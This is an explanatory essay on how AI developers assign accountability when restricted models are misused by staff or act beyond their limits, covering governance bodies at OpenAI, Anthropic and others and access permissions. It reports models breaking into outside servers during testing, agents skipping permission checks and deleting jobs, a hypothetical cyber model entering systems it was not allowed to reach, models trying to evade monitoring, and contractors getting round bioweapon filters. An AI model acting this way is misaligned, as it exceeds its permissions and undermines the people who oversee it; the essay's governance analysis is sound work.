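# Internal accountability for misuse or escape of restricted AI capabilities inside developers

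## Restricted capabilities and what it means to answer for them

A restricted capability is an AI model, model version or tool that its developer withholds from the public, or limits to approved users, because of the harm it could do. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep such models for research, testing and a few outside partners, and their own employees use some of them every day. Internal accountability means the arrangements inside such a company that require a particular person to explain what happened and bear the consequences when somebody misuses one of these models or the model acts beyond its limits.

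The clearest example is a research model that the developer never releases. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed one called Model 2. The company's staff use it heavily for coding, data generation and agentic work, in which a model acts through software tools instead of only answering questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, another of the company's most advanced models, and had not gone through the full set of tests that precede a release, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) noted. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. Model 2 therefore meets the definition more because of its strength than because of any declared danger. This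 hardly matters for accountability, since an employee can do as much harm with a model the company withheld for routine reasons as with one it withheld as dangerous.

Developers also keep unsafeguarded models, which lack the refusals and filters of the released product. The industry usually calls them "helpful-only" because they comply with any request. Testers need them because a model's refusal to discuss a virus doesn't show how much it knows about it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which Anthropic gave participants a helpful-only copy of Mythos Preview to measure how much it helped them with virology protocols. The comparison groups had an older model or no model.

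Mythos Preview in its ordinary form is an example of a cyber-capable model open only to approved users. It can, without human help, find and exploit flaws that a program's makers do not know about. In April 2026, Anthropic opened it to a small set of cybersecurity partners instead of selling it generally. The same model is therefore subject to two different restrictions. The rules have to depend on the version and the route of access, because the product name alone does not show what a given user can do with it.

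### Misuse by a person and escape by a model

Misuse means a person using a restricted capability for a purpose nobody approved. Escape means a model acting outside the systems or permissions set for it, or its weights leaving the developer's control. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run it.

Anthropic has reported a clear case of misuse. In April 2026 it learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day, and nobody took any model weights. A clear case of escape came in July 2026,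 when OpenAI's models broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the think tank IAPS, base their scheme for risk reports on this division between insider threats, in which an employee or contractor abuses privileged access, and autonomous misbehaviour, in which a model takes harmful actions on its own. Either can lead to sabotage of the developer's research, direct misuse on a catastrophic scale or the theft of weights. For each, a developer should ask whether the person or model has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm unnoticed. An argument that a model lacks the means weakens with every more capable successor. An argument that it lacks the opportunity is only as good as the last serious attempt to break the controls. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to rely mostly on arguments about motive in the long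 run, though motive is the hardest of the three to measure because a model may behave well only while it is being tested.

Companies make the same distinction in their own documents. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers harm that comes largely from the model's own actions and excludes intentional harm by humans. This division is reasonable for an analysis but poor for an investigation, because real events can involve both.

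One such event appears in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, as recounted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). An employee whose AI use nobody monitored gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting further agents on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions still in force, those agents skipped the usual permission checks and ran without monitoring. An agent then deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by accident, and the deletions exposed the problem. On a strict reading, this might be neither misuse nor escape, since nothing in this account suggests that the employee had a bad purpose, and the agents were following inherited settings. Still, somebody had left the old instructions and the monitoring gap in place. A company that sends human misconduct to its security department and model behaviour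 to its alignment researchers could easily examine the employee's choice of task and the damage the model did, but never examine who was responsible for those lapses.

Work on insider risk has begun to consider people and AI models together. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum by Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, starts from the United States government's definition of an insider threat, which requires authorised access and action that does harm "wittingly or unwittingly". A model with credentials on a sensitive network can meet both conditions, yet most existing programmes refer only to a "person" or "personnel". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) draws on British guidance on human insiders to reach a compatible conclusion, that the risk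 can arise from knowing or unknowing collaboration between people and AI, or from an outsider who manipulates them.

On this view, an insider is anyone with authorised access, whether an employee, executive, contractor or AI agent. Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. They are writing about government agencies and contractors, and they concede that misbehaviour in contrived tests may not recur in ordinary use. The comparison works well enough for monitoring and access control, but not for accountability. A company can cut off a model's access or retire it, but the model has no job, reputation or money to lose, so a person has to answer for what it did.

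### Why the strongest models exist inside first

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the developer ever releases it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to systems available exclusively to the organisation that built them. Delaney and colleagues also count released models that employees run with fewer filters or wider permissions. The wider definition is more useful here because an engineer with an unfiltered copy of a public model has access to capabilities that the public does not.

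Insiders come first partly because a model has to exist before anyone can test it, a point PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes Anthropic making in its own defence. Testing also continues, in effect, through employees' ordinary use of the model. Before letting Mythos Preview act widely on internal systems, Anthropic held a new 24-hour review of the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use.

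The other reason is commercial. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may earn its developer more by speeding up the next model than by serving customers, and releasing it gives competitors some of that benefit. Stix and colleagues expected this incentive to make developers keep models internal for longer. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. The only public figure for GPT-5 is an outside evaluator's three weeks of access, and OpenAI may have used the model internally for longer. Mythos Preview was available within Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. Model 2 may never be released.

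Employees also use models under different conditions from outside customers, who reach them through a metered and logged interface with narrow permissions. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe employees who can rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools, and internal systems that can read company code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. An employee with the right permissions could make such a system do harm, either deliberately or by accident through a badly written instruction.

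Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence when they wrote in April 2025, and parts of their account of life inside the companies are openly speculative. Their most durable observation is that limiting a model to a chosen team or a few leaders, rather than opening it to the whole company, reduces both the number of people who could abuse it and the number who could notice abuse. Compartmentation, the practice of limiting information to named people who need it for their work, therefore weakens accountability. The effect is greatest in a sensitive team, a unit whose work, models or clients are hidden from most of the company.

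By January 2026, Europe and the United States had rules that Kwon and Casper could examine, and they found three gaps. First, it is often unclear whether a rule covers internal use. Second, assessments take place at fixed moments, while internal systems change continuously. Third, regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist, so they do not know what to oversee. Users, independent researchers, journalists and rivals alert regulators to a released product, but an internal system produces no such signals. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, keep inspectors on site. Kwon and Casper conclude that internal deployment "entirely" removes the accountability that comes from public scrutiny.

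"Entirely" is now too strong. Anthropic has since published two risk reports that cover internal use, and the evaluation organisation METR examined part of the first. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of an internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with agreed access to people, models and records, could see more. But this scrutiny depends on the company's agreement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's own governance bodies, can request an external review of the reports but had not done so by August.

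Voluntary reports also omit risks that their writers have not noticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026 while the filters were still missing, did not treat those platforms as a source of risk, so readers could not have known to ask about them. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse. It also concluded that other undiscovered gaps of the same kind had become more likely.

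Some of the concealment is deliberate and sensible. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers send regulators their account of insider threats in a confidential annex, because publishing a description of the controls would help the people they are meant to stop. Even with good reporting, outsiders will see only part of what happens, so much depends on whether people inside the developer can be held accountable to each other.

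### The five questions

Doing a task, being responsible for it and being accountable for it are different things. An engineer or an AI agent may do the task. The person responsible has a duty to see that it is done properly, and can be a manager who never works on it herself. The person accountable must explain the result to someone with the power to judge it, and must face the consequences of that judgement. A company can delegate tasks freely and divide responsibility among several people, but accountability works badly when shared, because each person can blame the others.

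An accountable officer is a named person who must explain and bear the consequences of what happens within a defined remit. The role makes sense only if the officer also has decision rights (written authority to take specific steps, such as pausing a training run or restoring someone's access), because otherwise she answers for events she had no power to stop.

Whether accountability exists for a restricted capability depends on the answers to five questions:

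1. **Who answers?** The answer should be a person with a name, and a deputy for when that person is away. "The safety team" is not an answer.
2. **To whom?** It should be somebody who can judge the explanation and has no stake in accepting it.
3. **For what?** The remit should list the models, versions, users and kinds of event that it covers.
4. **On what evidence?** Logs, approvals and messages all count, provided that the person under examination does not have custody of them. Custody is control over where a record or a model is kept, who may open it and who may delete it.
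5. **With what consequence?** This runs from loss of access to dismissal, and it has to be able to reach the officer as well as the engineer.

### A hypothetical case

In this invented case, a developer keeps an unsafeguarded cyber model so that its testers can measure how well it breaks into practice networks. One tester, an engineer with valid access, believes that a supplier has been ignoring her warnings about a security flaw. She points the model at the supplier's real network to prove that she is right. The model finds the flaw. It also finds a stored password and uses it to enter the systems of one of the supplier's customers, which she had not asked it to do and its permissions did not allow.

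The first intrusion is misuse, although the engineer meant well. The second is an escape that her misuse made possible. The engineer and the model carried out the intrusions, but the manager who approves the purposes of each test was responsible for keeping the model on practice networks. In a company that has clearly assigned these responsibilities, the officer for restricted cyber models is accountable to a board committee for every use of the unsafeguarded version, including use by people with valid access. The committee works from logs that the security department keeps. The engineer loses her access at once and perhaps her job later. The company suspends the version until someone has fixed its permissions, and the committee decides whether the officer should stay in the role.

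Suppose no one person is accountable for the incident. The security department treats it as employee misconduct, the researchers treat it as odd model behaviour, and each closes its part of the case. Neither is responsible for finding out why a test model could reach the open internet.

Or suppose there is an officer, but she reports to the head of the testing programme. The head receives her explanation and has the strongest reason to accept it, because he or she needs the model back in service by the end of the month.

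A badly drawn remit also weakens accountability, but less visibly. If an officer's remit covers "deployed models" and the company has never counted test versions as deployed, she can truthfully say that an incident involving a test version was not her responsibility.

Missing evidence is worse, because the other answers depend on evidence. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of flagged traffic. If a similar setting covered the engineer's account, she could claim that she had targeted a practice network and that the model had gone outside it. The committee could not tell what she had instructed from what the model had done on its own, so it would have no fair basis for deciding what to do about either.

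In the final case, only the consequence is missing. The officer explains what happened, the committee listens, and the logs and report are complete and accurate, but the engineer's password still works afterward.

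## Officers, committees and boards at the leading developers

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated alternate decides whether a model is safe enough to release. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with an officer appointed for this purpose. Each company also has a board, and a foundation or trust that chooses some or all of the directors. Only these bodies could hold a chief executive accountable for a bad decision. Their written powers mostly concern model releases and the choice of directors, but a restricted model that only employees use may never come up for release.

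### OpenAI's advisers, chief executive and foundation

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, oversees the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks (version 2, April 2025). Before a deployment, the group reads one report on what the model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. It then judges how much risk remains with the safeguards in place and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

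Leadership can accept or reject this advice. The final decision belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternate, as Stokel-Walker reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026). The advisers have no veto, and because they are executives who work for the person they advise, they have some reason to avoid arguments they expect to lose. Their advice still helps to hold him accountable as long as the company records it, because he cannot reject a written recommendation and later claim that nobody warned him.

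OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches the "High" level of danger. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy the model. The advisory group may therefore never assess whether an unreleased model below Critical has sufficient safeguards.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI created it in May 2024 as a committee of its board, and by the following February OpenAI (2025) was describing it as able to delay a release until the company had resolved any safety concerns. The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, under the control of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation.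 The committee now sits within the foundation. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI cannot remove this power just by revising its own policy, because the attorney general is also a party to the agreement.

The foundation owns 26% of the commercial company but can appoint and remove all of its directors. If the committee and Altman were in open conflict, the foundation could replace the commercial directors with people willing to dismiss him.

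These powers are less useful for a restricted model, because the most explicit stopping power in the agreement, an order to halt a release, does not affect a model that employees are already using. The committee could perhaps restrict that use by requiring a change in safety procedures, such as a rule about who may run the model, but the directors would have to know about the model. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge OpenAI's governance because the company need not make much public. She considers the agreement stronger than earlier proposals but worries that "the potential for profits" may dazzle the many foundation directors who also sit on the commercial board. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board.

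In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher and former OpenAI employee, joined the foundation's board and the committee. He also attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three. He warned that these figures express his beliefs and do not come from a model. He does not think that the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify. His appointment gives the committee a member who can scrutinise technical safety arguments, but it does not change the committee's legal powers.

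A second OpenAI policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, covers the company's legal obligations. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees the most serious risks for European purposes. These provisions identify which company a regulator should contact, but not who must explain an incident.

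The same document lists the offices that may propose changes to it: the Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight". The framework gives none of the listed officers the power to stop a training run or withdraw a model. In describing how models are approved for continued development and internal use, OpenAI mentions the recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts but does not say who gives the approval. For deployment decisions, it refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework*.

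The scope is also narrow. OpenAI applies the framework's risk assessments to models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around oversight. Employee misuse of an internal model seems to fall under the framework's general security measures, such as staff screening and monitoring, rather than these assessments. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face intrusion, so parts of this arrangement may change.

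### Anthropic's officer, board, trust and founders

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. The first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

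Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), a commentary by a member of an OECD expert group on AI risk, describes the policy's process for risk reports. The chief executive and the officer together make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans for development or deployment. OpenAI's advisers, by contrast, can only make recommendations. Because the decision covers development, Anthropic's officer also has a say over models that the company does not intend to release.

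How much this matters depends on what happens when the two disagree. If both must consent, the officer can veto a project that the chief executive wants, but if the chief executive's view prevails, the officer can only advise. Sharma similarly asks what happens when management, the board and the trust disagree, and who makes sure that the necessary approvals arrive before work proceeds.

The two executives cannot decide alone if Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because rival systems already create much of the same danger and its own model would add relatively little. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then explicitly approve the risk report. The requirement makes sense, since a company could use this argument to justify a model that it would struggle to defend as safe in its own right, and the people who make the argument also profit from it. But it depends on somebody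 recognising that the report relies on this argument. A report that mentions competitors only in passing, to support a case that supposedly holds without them, might never go to the trust for approval.

Anthropic said in its prospectus that it decides on development and deployment case by case, and that before each release its Frontier Red Team analyses capabilities that could help cyberattackers. The company may then delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board helps with oversight. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither account describes the committee as having the power to stop work on its own. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of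 Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate that such decisions go to the board.

The trust's main power is over the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees are meant to be independent, have no financial stake in the company, and know fields such as national security, public policy and AI safety. The trust holds a special share, called Class T, which generally lets it choose and dismiss four of the seven directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, so it would have to install directors willing to do so.

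Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the trust the right to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers, and committed Anthropic to briefing it regularly. The trust also contributes a closing commentary to Anthropic (2026), the company's public benefit report, so it can speak publicly without calling a vote. These descriptions don't mention any power for the trust to halt a training run or suspend an internal model.

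However, Anthropic's seven co-founders would control the company's voting power (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. It belongs to a company whose members are the co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, his sister Daniela. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*), and a majority of them directs it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). While all seven remain, any four can therefore outvote all public shareholders combined.

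That summary leaves out the trust. The 50.1% applies to general shareholder business and the election of the other three directors, but not to the election of the Class T directors. On paper, the trust chooses the board's majority and the founders choose its minority, so the founders cannot use their ordinary votes to protect a chief executive whom the board wants to remove.

The trust's majority of one is fragile. According to Sharma, the trust needs additional approval for one of its seats. The pseudonymous writer loops found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that one of the trust's four seats was empty on 7 October 2026, before the company's shares were listed. The board then had three members elected by the trust and three others, including the Amodeis, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If the board had split evenly over one of his own projects, he could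 have decided the matter himself, unless another rule barred him from voting. The writer expected Anthropic to amend its charter again before the listing, so the rule on ties may have changed.

The founders have other advantages. Because the trust controls a majority of seats, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement of an independent nominating committee. KSL reported that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, on that committee. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but he thinks it serves good corporate governance and doubts that it serves AI safety.

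Outside shareholders can do little to enforce the trust's terms. According to Sharma, an investor or group can go to court only after holding at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and must keep that stake throughout the case. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, such a stake could cost on the order of $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity have their own enforcement rights, so those already part of the arrangement can enforce it most easily.

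### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

It is harder to identify who is responsible at the other three companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve developers and finds a passage on accountability in each. That count does not show whether any of these passages gives an official the power to stop something.

METR found that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all set conditions for halting deployment, and that all but xAI's also set conditions for halting development. This omission is serious for restricted models, because an unreleased model can do harm even when nobody plans to deploy it. xAI also says that it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures, which leaves it free not to use them.

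Meta's commitment is firmer. It says "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. But "we" does not identify who decides that the model has reached the threshold and that no remedy will work, and a research director and a security director could easily disagree on both. Meta's 2025 policy left the approval of models to a "leadership team", after a review by research and product staff and, where necessary, reviewers from other disciplines. The team has the power to decide, but no single member has to answer for the decision.

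The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework said that when a model came close to a dangerous capability, one or more corporate councils, including the company's AGI Safety Council, would review and approve the plan for dealing with it. This role is more than advisory because a council can refuse approval. But a council also spreads responsibility among its members, and an outsider could not tell from that version alone who would have to explain a bad approval. In 2025, xAI instead spoke of assigning particular risks to "risk owners". A risk owner is a single person, but someone responsible for reducing a risk can do little without the power to suspend the model that causes it.

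The table sets out the five companies' arrangements. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI it reflects policies of 2025.

| Company | Who assesses or recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Where the power to stop is weak or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designated alternate | Safety and Security Committee, for releases; the foundation, by replacing directors | Safety, security and compliance heads may propose policy changes but receive no power to stop work; the committee's explicit halt covers releases |
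| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team on cyber risk before a release; company risk reports more broadly | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, where the case relies heavily on rivals' risks; the trust, by replacing directors | No stated rule for a split between the two deciders; no separate power to halt for the board's safety committee |
| Google DeepMind | Company staff who test models against capability thresholds | Corporate councils, which approve the response | Not clear | Policy sets conditions for halting but the decision is collective |
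| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Not clear | Policy commits the company to stop but names no individual who must act |
| xAI | Risk owners for particular risks | Not clear | Not clear | Owners have a duty to reduce risk without a stated power to halt; no conditions for halting development |

The boards of these three companies may take on a larger role, since all three signed the September 2026 White House accord, whose terms include a board committee.

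### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

The trust at Anthropic and the foundation at OpenAI both ultimately rely on the power to change who runs the company. OpenAI's directors have used that power once. On 17 November 2023 the board, which then belonged to the non-profit, dismissed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and investors pressed for his return. Four days later Altman was set to return as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him were set to leave.

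The directors had the votes to remove Altman, and he lost his post as soon as they used them. But they could not run the company without its staff and money, and the people who controlled those had no seat on the board. The decision was therefore reversed without anyone having to find a flaw in the board's legal authority. The outcome was also a warning to later directors, because the chief executive got his job back and most of the directors who had acted against him lost their seats.

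The episode is limited evidence about safety decisions because an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, though Stokel-Walker notes that people still contest what happened. The board had also given employees only a vague phrase to weigh against a leader they knew. This one case cannot show whether directors would receive more support if they gave staff the record of a specific breach, with the warnings that the chief executive had ignored, or whether employees with valuable shares would prefer not to look at it.

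The crisis at OpenAI shows why smaller powers are worth having. A committee can halt a release for a month without forcing anyone to choose between the company and its leader, so its decision is more likely to hold. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee received written authority to halt releases after the crisis, and this is probably a more usable check on Altman than the foundation's right to replace the entire commercial board. A similar power over internal models, to suspend a named model or a group's access to it, would be even less disruptive because it would not affect customers, at least at first.

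The longer route looks difficult at Anthropic. The trustees would have to agree that the chief executive should go, elect directors who shared their view and keep them in place while they acted. The other founders would still hold the Class F share. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave to defeat their board in 2023, whereas Anthropic's could help the founders defeat the trust by voting, if Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly. This gives a popular chief executive a good deal of protection. Frazier called the choice of five people to oversee such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which he thinks could either preserve the company's mission or weaken the trust's independence.

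Money affects all of these powers. Sharma suggests that before a launch the board should have the chief financial officer model a 90-day delay, including the continuing computing bills and the promises to customers that the company would break. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the directors are unlikely to order it. He also proposes that anyone who overrides a safeguard should have to record a name and reasons before the release. Both measures are inexpensive, and the second would work equally well for internal and public models.

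### Whether one person should lead both research and safety

Committees and boards learn most of what they know from executives below them, so it matters who those executives are and what else they are responsible for. On 11 July 2026, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both the research and the safety teams would replace OpenAI's departing head of safety. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its servers five days later, so the change was not a response to the public reaction.

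A second report concerned OpenAI's preparedness team, whose job was to assess whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways to contain them. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and argued that no single team now had a complete view. The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

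Both sides describe separate leaders for separate dangers and disagree only about whether those leaders and their staff still amount to a team. For accountability, it matters more that OpenAI named the executive above them, which Constantin says it had not done before. It remains unclear how Jain's post relates to the combined role reported in July. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, then only three months old, lists a head of preparedness and a head of safety systems among those who may propose changes to it, but OpenAI's statement mentioned neither title. An employee who relied on the policy to find the right person to tell about a dangerous model might have had to ask colleagues.

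A developer has good reasons to put research and safety under one leader. Safety staff need early access to a model, computing power to test it and the attention of the people who train it, and the head of research controls all three. A separate head of safety may hear about an exploratory model only after half the company has started using it. Joint leadership can also bring safety into the design of a model, when changes are easier to make, and it prevents one executive from blaming another for a failure. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic told investors capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing" in its culture. That claim has some merit, since a model that ignores its instructions is both dangerous and hard to sell.

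The case against combining the two roles is that safety and research aims sometimes conflict, and those conflicts involve the decisions for which a company needs accountability. If a new model speeds up research by a third but has twice tried to get around its monitoring, a head of safety with no research targets can recommend that everyone stop using it. A head of both has to weigh that recommendation against her own deadlines, and may get it wrong in good faith without anyone above her learning that there was a conflict. When two people hold the roles, their disagreement has some chance of reaching the chief executive or the board.

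Separating safety from research can also fail, because a safety department that never sees the training plans may assess the wrong models. Nobody has published a comparison of whether companies with joint or separate leadership catch more problems, and OpenAI's change is too recent to be strong evidence. It seems reasonable for one executive to direct research and safety work from day to day, so long as that executive does not also control what the board hears about safety. The leaders responsible for cyber and biological risk would need to be able to report directly to Kolter's committee, including the right to tell it that their own superior had overruled them.

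## Who may use, copy or change a restricted model

An officer can answer for a restricted model only if she knows who has access to it and what that access lets them do. Developers grant several kinds of access, which differ most in whether the company can undo a mistake. Revoking an employee's login stops her from sending the model more questions, but it doesn't disable a copy of the weights she has already saved to a private drive.

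### Five kinds of permission

The most common kind of permission is to query a model, which means sending it instructions and reading its answers. Developers disclose a fair amount about this permission when the users are outsiders. Anthropic lets outside organisations use Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in important software. Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* reported that each new partner had to meet the company's security requirements first. For ordinary customers, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that verification varies with how they reach its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

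Developers publish much less about their own staff. Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators, in confidence, roughly how many employees and contractors hold each kind of access. This is a modest request, since a company that could not produce these numbers would have trouble knowing whom to question after an incident. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that some of their proposals on insiders go beyond current practice.

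A second permission removes the model's safeguards. A developer can give someone a helpful-only version or switch off the classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. Classifiers can also be missing without anyone having chosen to remove them, as on Anthropic's contractor platforms, and the prospectus lists accidental disabling among the company's risks. Anthropic discloses that helpful-only versions exist and describes some of the tests that use them. Delaney and colleagues would have developers also disclose how many people can access these versions, and test whether the ordinary version refuses clearly harmful requests from authorised staff. If it does, an employee who wants dangerous help must either get around the refusals or ask for the helpful-only version, and both leave traces in a well-kept log.

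Of the ways to change a model, editing its system prompt takes the least skill. The system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation, so anyone who can edit it can alter the model's behaviour for all its users at once. xAI has published the prompts of its chatbot Grok since May 2025. Publication is a useful check on a public chatbot because users can compare the prompt with the chatbot's behaviour. It would be less useful for an internal model whose only users work for the developer.

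Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, changes a model's weights. Delaney and colleagues treat it as a separate tier of access and cite research that found it can weaken safeguards even when the user doesn't intend it. A company should therefore apply the same approval standard to fine-tuning as to removing safeguards.

Permission to copy the weights includes every other permission, because anyone with a copy can query the model, remove its safeguards and retrain it on machines the developer never sees. Delaney and colleagues also ask for a count of the people who have this access, including to retired models that are still highly capable. Retired models are easy to forget, and a company may guard its newest model closely while leaving last year's on a server that half the engineering staff can reach.

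### One request from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher wants to test whether her company's monitoring would detect a restricted cyber model hiding a back door in ordinary code. The safeguarded version refuses to write back doors, so she asks for ten days of access to the unsafeguarded one.

The requester first states in writing her purpose, the model version, the kind of permission she needs, the machines the model may access, and why the ordinary version will not do. She is then accountable for the accuracy of this request and for staying within it. The request is dated and she cannot edit it after submitting it, so it serves as proof of what she stated. If she wrote only "cyber research", almost any later use would fit, and nobody could show that she had misused the model.

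The manager in charge of the model then approves or refuses the request. He should not work on her project, so that he can weigh her need against the danger without sharing her deadline. If he approves, he signs a decision recording his reasons and conditions, and he is answerable for judging that the purpose was good enough and the test machines were properly sealed off. The accountable officer answers for the whole process, including whether managers ever refuse requests, but does not sign each one.

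Approval to use a restricted model has a time limit. If a researcher is approved for ten days, the access system should cut her off automatically on the tenth, because permission that lasts until somebody remembers to cancel it often lasts longer than it is needed. If she wants more time, she applies again, and whoever grants the extension is accountable for it. The expiry dates in the access system show how long each approver allowed her access.

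She works alone for most of the ten days, but a few commands require a second person. These might include copying weights, connecting the model to a network outside the test or turning off its logging. The software will not run such a command until a colleague has read it and confirmed it from his own account. Delaney and colleagues list this control, multi-party authorisation, among those that developers should report. The colleague is then responsible for checking that the command fits the approved purpose, and the log records both accounts with the command.

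Two-person authorisation also protects honest employees. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that outsiders might pressure staff into sharing sensitive data, or take jobs at the company under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Threatening an employee achieves less if she cannot export the weights by herself. Habit weakens the control, because a colleague who confirms forty commands a day will stop reading them. Two people under the same impatient manager may also give little more protection than one. The officer could measure how carefully people check commands by occasionally sending through one that they should reject.

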